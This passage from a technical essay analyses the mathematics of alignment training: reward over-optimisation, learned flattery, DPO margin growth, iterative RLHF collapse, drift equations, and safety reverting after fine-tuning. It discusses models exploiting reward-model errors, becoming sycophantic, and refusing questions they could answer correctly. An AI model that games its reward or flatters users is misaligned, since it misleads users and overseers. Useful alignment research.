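With an exponential tail exp(−t), both versions of this trick would gain 10 at a relative entropy of about 10, so going further into the tail would not reduce the relative entropy needed.

Heavy-tailed scores also undermine the Lyapunov proof, because the target π\* does not exist when Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, is infinite, and for a heavy-tailed score it is infinite for every β. A real model's replies are limited in length, so there are finitely many of them and Z is finite, but π\* may still put nearly all its probability on a few absurd replies. With β = 0.25, a reply with probability 10⁻²⁰ under the reference model becomes as likely under π\* as all ordinary replies together if its score is 11.5 higher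 than theirs.

The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the score and the relative entropy. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 replies from a chat model were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, since using its best result in 1% of replies would have raised the average score by about 0.02 at a relative entropy of 13. However, the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

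If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, a weaker penalty does lead to better replies, without limit if true value has no upper limit. But over-optimisation occurs even though the tested scores looked light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. They give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution, replies with values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other replies have no error. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks out middling replies with large errors. (They state that the average true value tends to 0. It tends to 1, but their conclusion stands, because it stays bounded while the score grows.)

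### Better penalties and better reward models

Limiting the range of the scores rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can distort the objective when large gains or losses matter, as they do for an agent that trades shares. It also wouldn't have helped in the flattery example, where the scores were only 1.0 and 1.5.

Another remedy is to use the chi-squared divergence as the penalty. It averages the squared ratio π/π_ref under the reference model and subtracts 1, so it penalises large increases in rare replies much more heavily than relative entropy does. In the example with tail 1/t³, making the one-in-a-billion errors as common as one in a hundred gives a penalty of about 100,000 instead of 0.15, and the more extreme version gives 10 million. The average error can rise by at most the square root of the product of this divergence and the variance of the errors. In 2024, Audrey Huang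 and colleagues used this divergence in a training method with proven guarantees against over-optimisation, under assumptions about the data and the model.

One can also improve the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models trained on more data were less prone to over-optimisation. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and lowered a reply's score when the models disagreed about it, which greatly reduced over-optimisation in their tests. For example, if the reward models' scores average 1.5 for the flattering answer, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and 1.0 for the honest answer, with a standard deviation of 0.1, subtracting one standard deviation leaves both at 0.9. The language model then keeps giving the flattering answer 50% of the time.

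This works only if the reward models make different mistakes. If all of them learned from people who liked compliments, they will all score flattery highly. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for both answers, the corrected scores are 1.4 and 0.9, and the limit is 88% flattery as before. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it, because the members share some errors. Disagreement can therefore help find replies poorly covered by the reward models' training data, but it can't reveal a bias in the human judgements.

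### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It uses the formula for π\* in reverse, reading the difference in reward between two replies from how the model's log-odds between them differ from the reference model's. Call this difference the margin m. For a pair in which a person preferred one reply, the loss is

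log(1 + exp(−βm)).

This is the one-parameter loss from the section on the training loss, with βm in place of w. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, follow the margin for a single pair under gradient flow:

dm/dt = β/(1 + exp(βm)).

The margin, like w, grows without limit, and late in training it grows like log(β²t)/β. DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes moving away from the reference model, but no positive β stops this growth.

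Label smoothing changes that. It treats each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong, which adds a pull in the opposite direction:

dm/dt = β[(1 − ε)/(1 + exp(βm)) − ε/(1 + exp(−βm))].

This is zero only at m\* = log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, and the margin converges to m\* from both sides. The smoothed loss minus its lowest value is now a Lyapunov function with a finite target. Real disagreement between annotators has the same effect. If they prefer the flattering answer in 62% of comparisons, then ε is 0.38, and with β = 0.25 the margin settles at 2, which again means 88% flattery. If a single annotator compares the two answers once and chooses the flattering one, the unsmoothed model approaches 100% flattery.

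A finite margin can still be extreme. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, m\* is about 29, so training multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred reply by 6 trillion.

### The margin experiments

Xu and colleagues trained an open 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. With unsmoothed DPO at β = 0.1, the margin reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps. IPO, a related method whose loss is minimized at a finite margin, stayed near its predicted margin of 5. In six other models, DPO margins reached 204 to 629, while IPO margins ended between 0.5 and 7.2.

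The best quantitative support for the theory comes from runs in which they flipped some of the labels. The DPO margin fell from 1,041 with clean labels to 114, 97 and 64 with 5%, 10% and 20% flipped. The formula for m\* gives 130, 97 and 61 when the real β is divided by 4.4, a factor they had fitted to the run with clean labels.

The agreement is much looser in the test of label smoothing, which used 60,000 preference pairs and a DPO-like method called SimPO that has no reference model:

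| Smoothing ε | Margin from the formula | Measured final margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 1,605 |
| 0.03 | 35 | 1,264 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 832 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 455 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 341 |

The measured margins are in the predicted order but are more than 20 times larger than predicted. Xu and colleagues attribute the excess to interactions between pairs, which share the same parameters. They report only that the unsmoothed run's margin passed 500 and was still growing. Three of the smoothed runs also ended above 500, so a final margin after 5,000 steps doesn't show that a run has settled.

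The rate of growth is also uncertain. At β = 0.1 and a margin of 1,540, a pair's own gradient is about 10⁻⁶⁷ of its maximum, so either other pairs or Adam's rescaling of small gradients must have kept the margin growing.

Smoothing changed the models' quality only modestly. On a test of following checkable instructions, smoothed SimPO scored 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 percentage points higher than plain SimPO on three models, and the smallest gain was within the noise. Adding smoothing to DPO lowered its score by 1 point on average.

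The margin also does not show where the remaining probability goes. If the probability of the preferred reply falls from 10% to 1% and that of the rejected one from 10% to 0.001%, the log-odds between them rise from 0 to 6.9, but 99% of the probability is now on replies that nobody compared. In 2024 Noam Razin and colleagues found this effect in a model they were training to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate dropped from 74% to 33% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful replies.

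### Falling output entropy

A model's replies usually become less varied during reinforcement learning. Ganqu Cui and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they trained models on mathematics and programming tasks, the entropy of the models' outputs dropped sharply early on, and performance levelled off as the entropy approached zero.

The natural policy gradient shows why. Under its equation, the Shannon entropy S of the replies changes at the rate

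dS/dt = −(covariance of ln π(y) and a(y) under π).

Entropy falls when training favours replies that are already more likely. This is often the case for a well-trained model, and reinforcement then makes its likely replies even more likely.

As with Fadli's ethical entropy, low entropy shows only that the model has settled, not that its replies are good. In the flattery example, entropy would fall in exactly the same way if the reward model's two scores were swapped and the model converged to 88% honesty. Entropy can also rise while behaviour gets worse. If the reference model flatters only 5% of the time, the original scores raise flattery to 28% and entropy from 0.20 to 0.59.

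Falling entropy can also stop training from correcting a bad habit, because in practice updates use only the replies that the model produces. If the honest answer has a probability of 0.1%, a batch of 64 replies to the same prompt contains it only about 6% of the time. Developers sometimes add an entropy bonus to keep rare replies from becoming even rarer, but the bonus preserves bad replies along with good ones.

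In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model gives several replies to a prompt and the update depends on how their scores differ. If all the scores are equal, there is no update. When replies are scored pass or fail, Xu and colleagues give the probability of equal scores as (1 − p)ᴷ + pᴷ, where K is the number of replies and p is the success rate. With eight replies, this probability is 92% at a success rate of either 1% or 99%, so the parameters hardly move whether the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

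## Systems whose training signal keeps changing

In the proofs so far, the loss, the noise or the reward model stays fixed while the model trains. In practice, developers train in phases, for example on general text, then human preferences, then programming tasks, then safety again. Each phase has its own objective, and convergence proofs for the separate phases do not combine into a proof for the sequence.

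### Stable phases in an unstable sequence

Let x be a model's shortfall in capability and y its shortfall in safety, so that the target is (0, 0). Suppose a round of safety training turns (x, y) into (2y, 0) and a round of capability training turns it into (0, 2x). The matrices for the two kinds of round are

A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

Two rounds of safety training take any state (x, y) to (2y, 0) and then to (0, 0), and two rounds of capability training also end at (0, 0). But if the developer starts at (1, 0) and alternates, a capability round gives (0, 2) and a safety round gives (4, 0). Each further pair of rounds multiplies the shortfall by 4, so after ten rounds it is 1,024.

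Each phase has its own Lyapunov function. For safety training, V = x² + 5y² works because one safety round reduces it to 4y². For capability training, 5x² + y² works likewise. But when the phases alternate, the safety function rises from 1 to 20 in the capability round and falls only to 16 in the next safety round.

One standard remedy is to find a common Lyapunov function, a single V that falls in both kinds of round, which proves convergence for every order and length of the phases. No such function exists in this example, because the alternating path grows without limit even from starts arbitrarily close to the target. If a capability round left a safety shortfall of only 0.4x instead of 2x, then x² + 5y² would fall in both kinds of round, to 4y² after a safety round and to 0.8x² after a capability round. The system would then converge even if safety training still doubled the shortfall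 it passes on, because the product of the two side effects, 2 × 0.4, is below 1.

For real training, a common Lyapunov function would be a measure that includes misalignment and falls, at least on average, even while the developer trains only for capability. An ordinary capability objective does not ensure this. Mixing safety data into every phase might help, but the developer would still have to show that the measure falls.

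The other standard remedy is a minimum time in each phase. Suppose each phase multiplies its own function by at most q per round, and neither function is ever more than m times the other. After n rounds and a switch, the new phase's function is at most mqⁿ times the value the old phase's function had when the old phase began. If mqⁿ is below 1, the shortfall shrinks from phase to phase. With the functions above, q is 0.8 and m is 5, so each phase must last at least eight rounds. Changing the weight from 5 to 20 gives q = 0.2 and m = 20, and two rounds are enough. A poorly chosen V can therefore make the developer wait much longer than necessary.

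This remedy assumes that each phase, if it ran long enough, would reach the same target. Usually nothing makes capability training end in the aligned set. If misalignment grows by 10% in each capability round and shrinks by 20% in each safety round, undoing ten capability rounds takes at least five safety rounds. The developer would have to know both rates, and the rates would have to hold in later phases. The order also matters for users, because a model released straight after the ten capability rounds has about 2.6 times the misalignment it had before them.

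### Data that react to the model

A developer chooses when to switch phases, but a model can also change its own training data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant more interest, and so makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the results, it uses data that the earlier model helped create.

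D(θ) is the distribution of the data after a model with parameters θ is deployed. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ), and deploying the new model changes the data again. A model is performatively stable if it already has the lowest average loss on the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model.

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which retraining converges to such a model:

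- The loss curves upwards in the parameters with curvature at least γ > 0 (strong convexity).
- Its gradient changes by at most β per unit change in the data or the parameters.
- The data distribution moves by at most ε per unit change in the parameters. The distance between distributions is how far, on average, one has to move probability to turn one into the other.

If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd. The gradients then differ by at most βεd, and if the loss has curvature γ, the retrained models differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. If ε < γ/β, every round of retraining brings any two models closer, so retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point. The distance to that model is a Lyapunov function, and the developer doesn't need to know the model in advance.

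For example, suppose a model predicts how much detail users want, and users get used to what they receive, so that their average request is 1 + eθ when the model predicts θ. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, and retraining follows

next θ = 1 + e × current θ.

For e = 0.5, a model that starts at 0 moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and settles at 2, halving its distance from 2 each round. For e = 1.1, it moves to 1, 2.1 and 3.31, reaches 15.9 after ten rounds and keeps growing. An equilibrium still exists at −10, but retraining moves the model away from it.

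Retraining can fail to converge if any of the three conditions is not met. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the loss is linear in θ and θ lies between −1 and 1. Under retraining, θ then jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data react to the model. Neural network losses are not strongly convex in the parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead lets the data depend on the model's predictions, which is more natural for networks because people react to what a model does, not to its weights. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, which excludes users who remember earlier versions.

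The condition on the data is often unrealistic too. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in outcomes. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the usual restrictions "patently false in practice". When the data react more strongly than the theorem allows, a stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems, many of them about fixed points, for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm.

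Their solution is a mixture, in which the developer draws a model at random from a list. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and no single prediction is stable. A mixture that predicts 0.499 half the time and 0.5 the other half is nearly stable, because its average squared error is 0.2505 and the best single prediction on the same data would have an error of 0.25.

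For convex losses, Farina and Perdomo's method can always find a nearly stable mixture of models, however the data change. It must deploy roughly as many models as the number of parameters times log(1/ε), where ε is now the tolerated gap. This is practical for a small model, but a network with a billion parameters would need more than a billion deployments. The guarantee also covers only the average over the mixture, so individual models in it can be much worse.

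Keeping old data can also help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems. In the example above with e = −1.1, retraining on the latest data overshoots further each time, but training on an equal mix of data from the last two models converges to about 0.48. With e = 1.1, the same mix only slows the divergence, because the model moves steadily in one direction instead of overshooting.

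### Stable models that are not the best ones

A performatively stable model is the best model for the data it produces, but a different model might have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X is 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction partly fulfils itself. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε). When each model is scored on the data it produces, the model with the lowest loss has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model has θ = 0.14 and a loss of 0.230, while the lowest-loss model has θ = 0.25 and a loss of 0.225.

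The stable model is accurate here, since it predicts 64% for X = 1 and that is the true probability. The model with the lower loss predicts 75% when the true probability is 67.5%, but its exaggerated forecasts make the outcome easier to predict. An AI system that made its users more predictable would lower its loss in the same way, so we can't define alignment as the lowest loss on the model's own data either.

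Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the stable model can even be the worst one when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where retraining is still certain to converge. For example, if the loss is ½θ² − zθ and the data is z = 0.8θ, retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 each round and converges to 0. But a model's loss on its own data is ½θ² − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at 0, so every round of retraining raises this loss.

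### Reward models that learn from the model they train

Training from human feedback often contains such a loop. Because a language model learns to exploit the errors of a fixed reward model, developers collect new judgements on its latest replies and retrain the reward model on them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study what this does. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

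They describe the loop as a leader–follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The language model is the leader, since its parameters θ determine which replies people judge. The reward model is the follower, with the parameters φ\*(θ) that best fit those judgements. Let J(θ, φ) be the usual objective, the average score minus the relative-entropy penalty. After the reward model has adapted, the language model achieves F(θ) = J(θ, φ\*(θ)), and by the chain rule

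dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)·(dφ\*/dθ).

Ordinary training follows only ∂J/∂θ, as if the reward model were fixed. The remaining term, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering gradient, describes how the language model's replies will change the reward model.

A one-dimensional version of their linear model shows what goes wrong without it. A reply is a single number y, say its level of detail, and its true quality is U = 10·exp(−0.3(y − 2)²), which peaks at y = 2. The reward model can only give scores proportional to detail, wy, and the penalty for moving away from the reference is 0.1y². For a given w the best reply is y = 5w. The reward model then observes the quality of that reply and changes w by 0.005(U − wy)y. Starting from w = 0.2:

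| Round | Reply y | Score wy | True quality U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.89 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 3.72 | 2.77 | 4.1 |
| Limit | 3.96 | 3.14 | 3.1 |

The score rises throughout, while quality peaks and then collapses. At the end, the reward model has no error on the replies it is given. It has correctly learned that replies at 3.96 are worth 3.14, but it still gives more detail a higher score, even though less would be better. The distance to 3.96 falls every round and is a Lyapunov function for the collapse.

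Gauthier and colleagues prove convergence to a suboptimal equilibrium like this for linear reward models with any number of dimensions, if the learning rate is small enough and some further conditions hold. With several dimensions, the language model is also limited to moving along the line on which it started, because each update changes the length of the reward model's weight vector but never its direction.

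At y = 3.96 the ordinary gradient is zero, but the steering term is −4.5, which pushes strongly towards less detail. If training followed both terms, it would maximise F = U − 0.1y² and settle near y = 1.94, with a quality of 9.99. −F would then be a Lyapunov function, because F can never fall under gradient flow on F. Under ordinary training, however, F rises from 7.3 to about 9.5 and then falls to 1.6.

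F matches true quality in this example because the reward model fits the judgements exactly and the judgements are right. If the judges overrate flattery, F overrates it too. In general, the steering term favours any reply that moves the reward model towards higher scores, whether or not those scores are deserved.

### Results of the steering correction

The exact steering term takes too much computation for large networks, so Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), which adds an approximation of the term to the reward. For a reward model trained on squared error, the correction is −(r − U)·|∇r|², where r is the score, U the true quality and ∇r the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. This correction lowers the reward for replies scored above their true quality and raises it for replies scored below.

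This "relaxed" version requires U, which a developer does not have. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed in its last update, on the reasoning that if retraining lowered a score, the score had been too high.

Both toy experiments used the relaxed version. In the first, replies had 50 dimensions, three of which affected quality, and the reward model was linear. Ordinary training increasingly exploited the other 47 dimensions and quality fell, while FPO ended close to the best reply. In the second, replies had 10 dimensions and the reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Ordinary training approached the best reply and then drifted away over 4,000 rounds, while FPO converged to it. This result held across five random seeds.

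Simpler measures also worked in the second experiment. With 256 units per layer instead of 32, the collapse largely disappeared. Enlarging the store of recent replies from 1 to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping the full history let ordinary training approach the best reply. The measures that worked don't require knowing a reply's true quality when updating the language model, so they may be more useful in practice than the relaxed correction.

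The language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, with and without the correction. A frozen copy of the same model took the place of human judges and ranked replies higher when it assigned them higher probability. In each of 500 rounds, the model being trained wrote eight short replies to a prompt and learned to imitate the highest-scoring one. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

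| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The version that consults the judge about each candidate reply made the large gain. The lookahead version's advantage was small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029; a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Its estimate of the reward model's error had the right sign about 93% of the time, though. All three models scored about the same on general knowledge tests.

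Part of the relaxed version's gain may come from caution. The comparison instructions told Qwen to punish confident falsehoods, and in some published examples the model trained with relaxed FPO declined to answer questions that the ordinarily trained model answered correctly, such as whether any common vaccine permanently alters DNA. Gauthier and colleagues compared the trained models with one another but not with the original model, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training made the model less truthful.

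The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that a single best φ\*(θ) exists and changes smoothly with θ. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption in the neural-network experiment, and it failed at all 81 points they tested, with curvatures as low as −10.2. Their approximation still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. But where the curvature is negative, the full formula no longer describes how a best-fitting reward model would respond. In the language-model experiment, the loss was convex because only the reward model's last layer was trainable, and it would not be convex if the whole reward model were trained.

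### Equations that assume the drift

Another approach is to write an equation for alignment itself and study where alignment settles. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat alignment as something that needs continuing maintenance. They argue that the work AI agents can do is growing faster than people's capacity to check it, and that this gap increases the pressure on alignment to drift. A fixed amount of oversight can then sustain alignment only until that pressure reaches a certain level.

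A simple equation captures this idea. Let a be the degree of alignment, from 0 to 1, T the strength of oversight and δ the strength of drift:

da/dt = T(1 − a) − δa.

Oversight corrects the misaligned share of a system at rate T, while drift makes the aligned share misaligned at rate δ. The equilibrium is T/(T + δ), so with T = 1 and δ = 0.25, alignment settles at 0.8 from every starting value. The squared distance to 0.8 is a Lyapunov function, so even a system that starts fully aligned declines to 0.8. No finite amount of oversight can raise the equilibrium to 1 while drift continues. If δ rises to 1, the equilibrium falls to 0.5, and returning it to 0.8 takes four times as much oversight.

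These results depend on the form of the equation, which nobody has derived from how models train. If oversight instead works only to the extent that the system is already aligned, perhaps because overseers rely on its honest reports, the repair term becomes Ta(1 − a) and the equilibrium is 1 − δ/T. With T = 1 and δ = 0.25, this is 0.75, close to the earlier figure. At δ = 1.2, however, alignment falls to zero, whereas the first equation still gives 0.45. Both equations fit the same verbal description, but only the second allows oversight to fail completely.

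The strengths T and δ are unlikely to stay constant either. Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of expert checkers to shrink as AI takes over the junior work through which people gain expertise. They also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. In the equation, such checking would raise the apparent T more than the real one. A developer could test a drift equation by measuring how fast behaviour worsens at several levels of oversight, but would first have to decide what the symbol a stands for.

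### A convergence claim that assumes its conclusion

Gaikwad and Doke (2025), in *NPO*, claim to prove that alignment loss converges under human feedback. NPO (Network Performance Optimizer) recommends repairs in large data centres, such as whether to take a faulty link out of service. Operators can approve or override each recommendation. An override counts as an alignment loss of 1, an approval as 0, and neutral or skipped responses fall in between. After each response y, which is now 1 for an approval and 0 for an override, the system updates its score R for that kind of situation by

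R ← R + η(y − R).

The first theorem assumes that operators' underlying preferences never change and that the noise in their feedback averages to zero. Its conclusions are that R tends to the average response and that the loss, now defined as |y − R|, tends to zero. The second conclusion is false when feedback is noisy. If operators approve a recommendation 80% of the time, then even with R at 0.8 the loss is 0.2 after an approval and 0.8 after an override, or 0.32 on average. The new definition also measures how well the system predicts its operators, not how good its recommendations are. If operators override every recommendation, R and |y − R| both go to zero, although the original alignment loss is 1 every time.

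The second theorem concerns the monitor that decides when to retrain the system, and it lists the convergence of alignment loss to zero among its assumptions. Its claim is that if the monitor's decisions match the ideal ones with a probability approaching 1, then they match with high probability, which restates the premise. The third theorem assumes that

loss at the next step ≤ present loss − (αF + βM),

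where F and M are non-negative corrections from feedback and monitoring that grow with the loss. This is the decrease condition for a Lyapunov function, the part that a proof would have to establish for the real updates. Even the claimed speed does not follow from it. If the total correction is the square of the loss, the loss falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is slower than the "at least linear" convergence in the paper.

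The system may still work well. Gaikwad and Doke report that in a year of use, operators overrode 16 recommendations, less than 1% of the total, and the average time to repair some kinds of incident fell by a third. But overrides reflect only the mistakes that operators noticed, and Gaikwad and Doke accept that unreliable feedback could lead the monitor to reinforce misaligned behaviour instead of correcting it.

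## Whether aligned behaviour returns after further training

The drift equations in the previous section use an assumed rate of alignment decay. Researchers can measure this rate by fine-tuning a model on new data and testing its behaviour along the way. Such experiments can test two kinds of stability: whether a system returns to its aligned state after a disturbance, and whether that state survives when the dynamics change.

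Training a model with one parameter w on the loss ½(w − 1)² moves w to 1. If a disturbance then knocks w to 0.5, the same training brings it back, which can be proved using the Lyapunov function V = ½(w − 1)². But if a customer fine-tunes the trained model on data whose loss is ½(w − 3)², w moves to 3 and V rises from 0 to 2. The proof is still correct, but it applies to the original training, which has stopped. A Lyapunov proof can allow for small disturbances, like the constant push in the first section, but fine-tuning replaces the whole loss. For the proof to cover fine-tuning, V would also have to fall during training on the new data.

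If the developer later resumes the original training, w starts from 3 and the question is again whether a displaced state returns.

### Rebound and driving forces

Huang and colleagues, who defined the alignment score S, derive how one fine-tuning step changes it. In the simplest case, a reply is a single word. Let π₊ be the model's distribution over acceptable replies, π₋ its distribution over unacceptable ones, and p the distribution of replies in the training data. To first order in the step size η,

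change in S = η·S(1 − S)·(driving force + rebound force),

driving force = (π₊ − π₋)·Kp,

rebound force = −(π₊ − π₋)·K[Sπ₊ + (1 − S)π₋].

K is a version of the neural tangent kernel from the section on the training loss, and describes how a training step on one reply changes the model's logits (unnormalised log-probabilities) for every reply. The driving force is positive if the training data push the model towards its acceptable replies more than towards its unacceptable ones. The expression in square brackets is the model's current distribution. The rebound force arises because training lowers the probability of replies that the model gives more often than they appear in the data. For longer replies, the formula sums such terms over all positions, and early words usually contribute most.

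The derivation assumes that the relative structure of K stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues rely on earlier tests of this assumption, which also fine-tuned all the parameters of base models for a limited time. They say it is unclear whether the assumption holds at industrial scale. The two-force formula covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given replies.

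A simplified case shows what the rebound force does by itself. Let K be the identity, so that training on one reply does not directly change the logits of any other, and let the driving force be zero. Then

dS/dt = S(1 − S)(−aS + b(1 − S)),

where a is the sum of the squared probabilities in π₊ and b is the same sum for π₋. Both would change during real training, but here they are constants. They measure narrowness: a is 1 if the model has a single acceptable reply and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ones.

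Full alignment (S = 1) and full misalignment (S = 0) are both unstable equilibria. From any starting score between them, S settles at b/(a + b), which is 0.25 for a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The relative entropy from (0.25, 0.75) to (S, 1 − S) falls at a rate of 0.8(S − 0.25)², so it is a Lyapunov function. This proves that the model ends up giving unacceptable replies three-quarters of the time.

The decline starts slowly. From S = 0.999, the score takes about 8 units of time to reach 0.9 and another 6 to reach 0.5. At time 4 it is still about 0.99, which a tester could easily mistake for stability.

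The simplified equation contains no memory of the earlier model, although the word "rebound" suggests one. If a share m of the training replies follows π₊ and the rest follow π₋, the two forces add up to (a + b)(m − S). The score then settles at m, so the model ends up behaving like the new data, whatever its earlier training was. In the example, a driving force of zero corresponds to m = 0.25, while m = 1 makes full alignment stable.

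### The three-stage experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They first trained each model briefly to follow instructions. They then taught it a behaviour in Stage 1, taught it the opposite in Stage 2, and repeated the Stage 1 training in Stage 3. Each stage used 8,192 examples, and they repeated the experiments with three random seeds.

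In the safety experiment, Stage 1 used safe replies to prompts from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, and Stage 2 used unsafe ones. This experiment excluded Qwen because its released version already had safety training. In a second experiment, Stage 1 taught harmful or incorrect advice and Stage 2 taught correct advice. A third experiment used positive and negative film reviews. A judge model scored safety on 1,000 prompts but misalignment on only 44.

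In Stage 2, both aligned and misaligned models quickly returned to their baseline scores, however long Stage 1 had lasted. A few training steps on good advice removed most of the misaligned behaviour. Huang and colleagues show the speed of return as curves but do not fit rates to them.

These reversals answer the question about changed dynamics, but they are weak evidence for a separate rebound force. Stage 2 trains directly on the opposite behaviour, so the driving force alone could explain the reversals. Huang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which Stage 2 also used Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers unrelated to safety. In Stage 1, they taught refusals at four levels of variety: one fixed sentence, ten sentences, ordinary safe replies, and safe replies rewritten in ten styles.

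Models with narrower safety training lost their safety faster in Stage 2, even when compared at the same safety score and even on Alpaca. This is consistent with the simplified equation, whose equilibrium at b = 0.2 is 0.17 for one fixed refusal (a = 1) and 0.67 for ten equally likely refusals (a = 0.1). However, Alpaca does not quite isolate the rebound force, because its answers generally comply with the request, so training on them also discourages refusals directly.

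Stage 3 tests whether a displaced state returns under its original dynamics. To make the comparison fair, Huang and colleagues started Stage 3 from Stage 2 models whose scores matched the baseline to within 0.005 for safety and 0.03 for misalignment. Models with a longer Stage 1 relearned the behaviour faster, which the researchers call rehearsal priming.

The earlier training still had an effect that the score did not show. In Gemma-2-2B, the typical probability per word of the Stage 1 safety replies was about 25% before any safety training. It was 32% after 128 steps of Stage 1 and a full reversal of the score, and 35% after 1,024 steps and a reversal. The trend was noisier for misalignment. Two models with the same score can therefore respond differently to the same training, so no equation in S alone can predict what happens next. The effect helps developers restore safety, but a realigned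 model may also become misaligned again quickly.

Huang and colleagues call their experiments "consistency evidence" because nobody can measure the two forces directly in a large model.

### Reversion towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain fast reversal by the sizes of the datasets. Their theorem applies to a model trained on a huge pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set and a tiny third set. As the third set grows, the model's fit to the pretraining and alignment sets worsens, at a rate inversely proportional to the size of each. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity, by analogy with two springs in series, where the softer one stretches more.

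The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. In practice the stages happen in sequence, and fine-tuning usually includes neither the pretraining data nor the alignment data. Any tendency to revert must then come from the parameters that earlier training produced. The evidence for elasticity in fine-tuning is therefore mainly experimental.

In the first, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and, to reverse the fine-tuning, later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. The reverse direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss may not mean that reversal is easier, because the earlier versions' outputs could be more predictable.

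The second experiment trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started with better scores, but their scores dropped faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues, who saw a rapid return to baseline however long Stage 1 had lasted. However, Ji and colleagues varied the number of different examples, while Huang and colleagues varied the number of training steps and kept the number of examples fixed. A higher starting point could also cause a faster drop. If every 100 bad examples halve a model's lead over the baseline, the first 100 reduce a lead of 0.4 by 0.2 but a lead of 0.2 by only 0.1. But the model with the larger lead would then never fall below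 the other, so this does not explain why the models trained on more good examples ended up worse.

Elasticity does not explain rehearsal priming either. A model that had fully reverted to its pretraining distribution should not relearn faster after a longer Stage 1. Huang and colleagues regard the two accounts as compatible, because a model can be pulled back towards pretraining and still keep a trace of later training.

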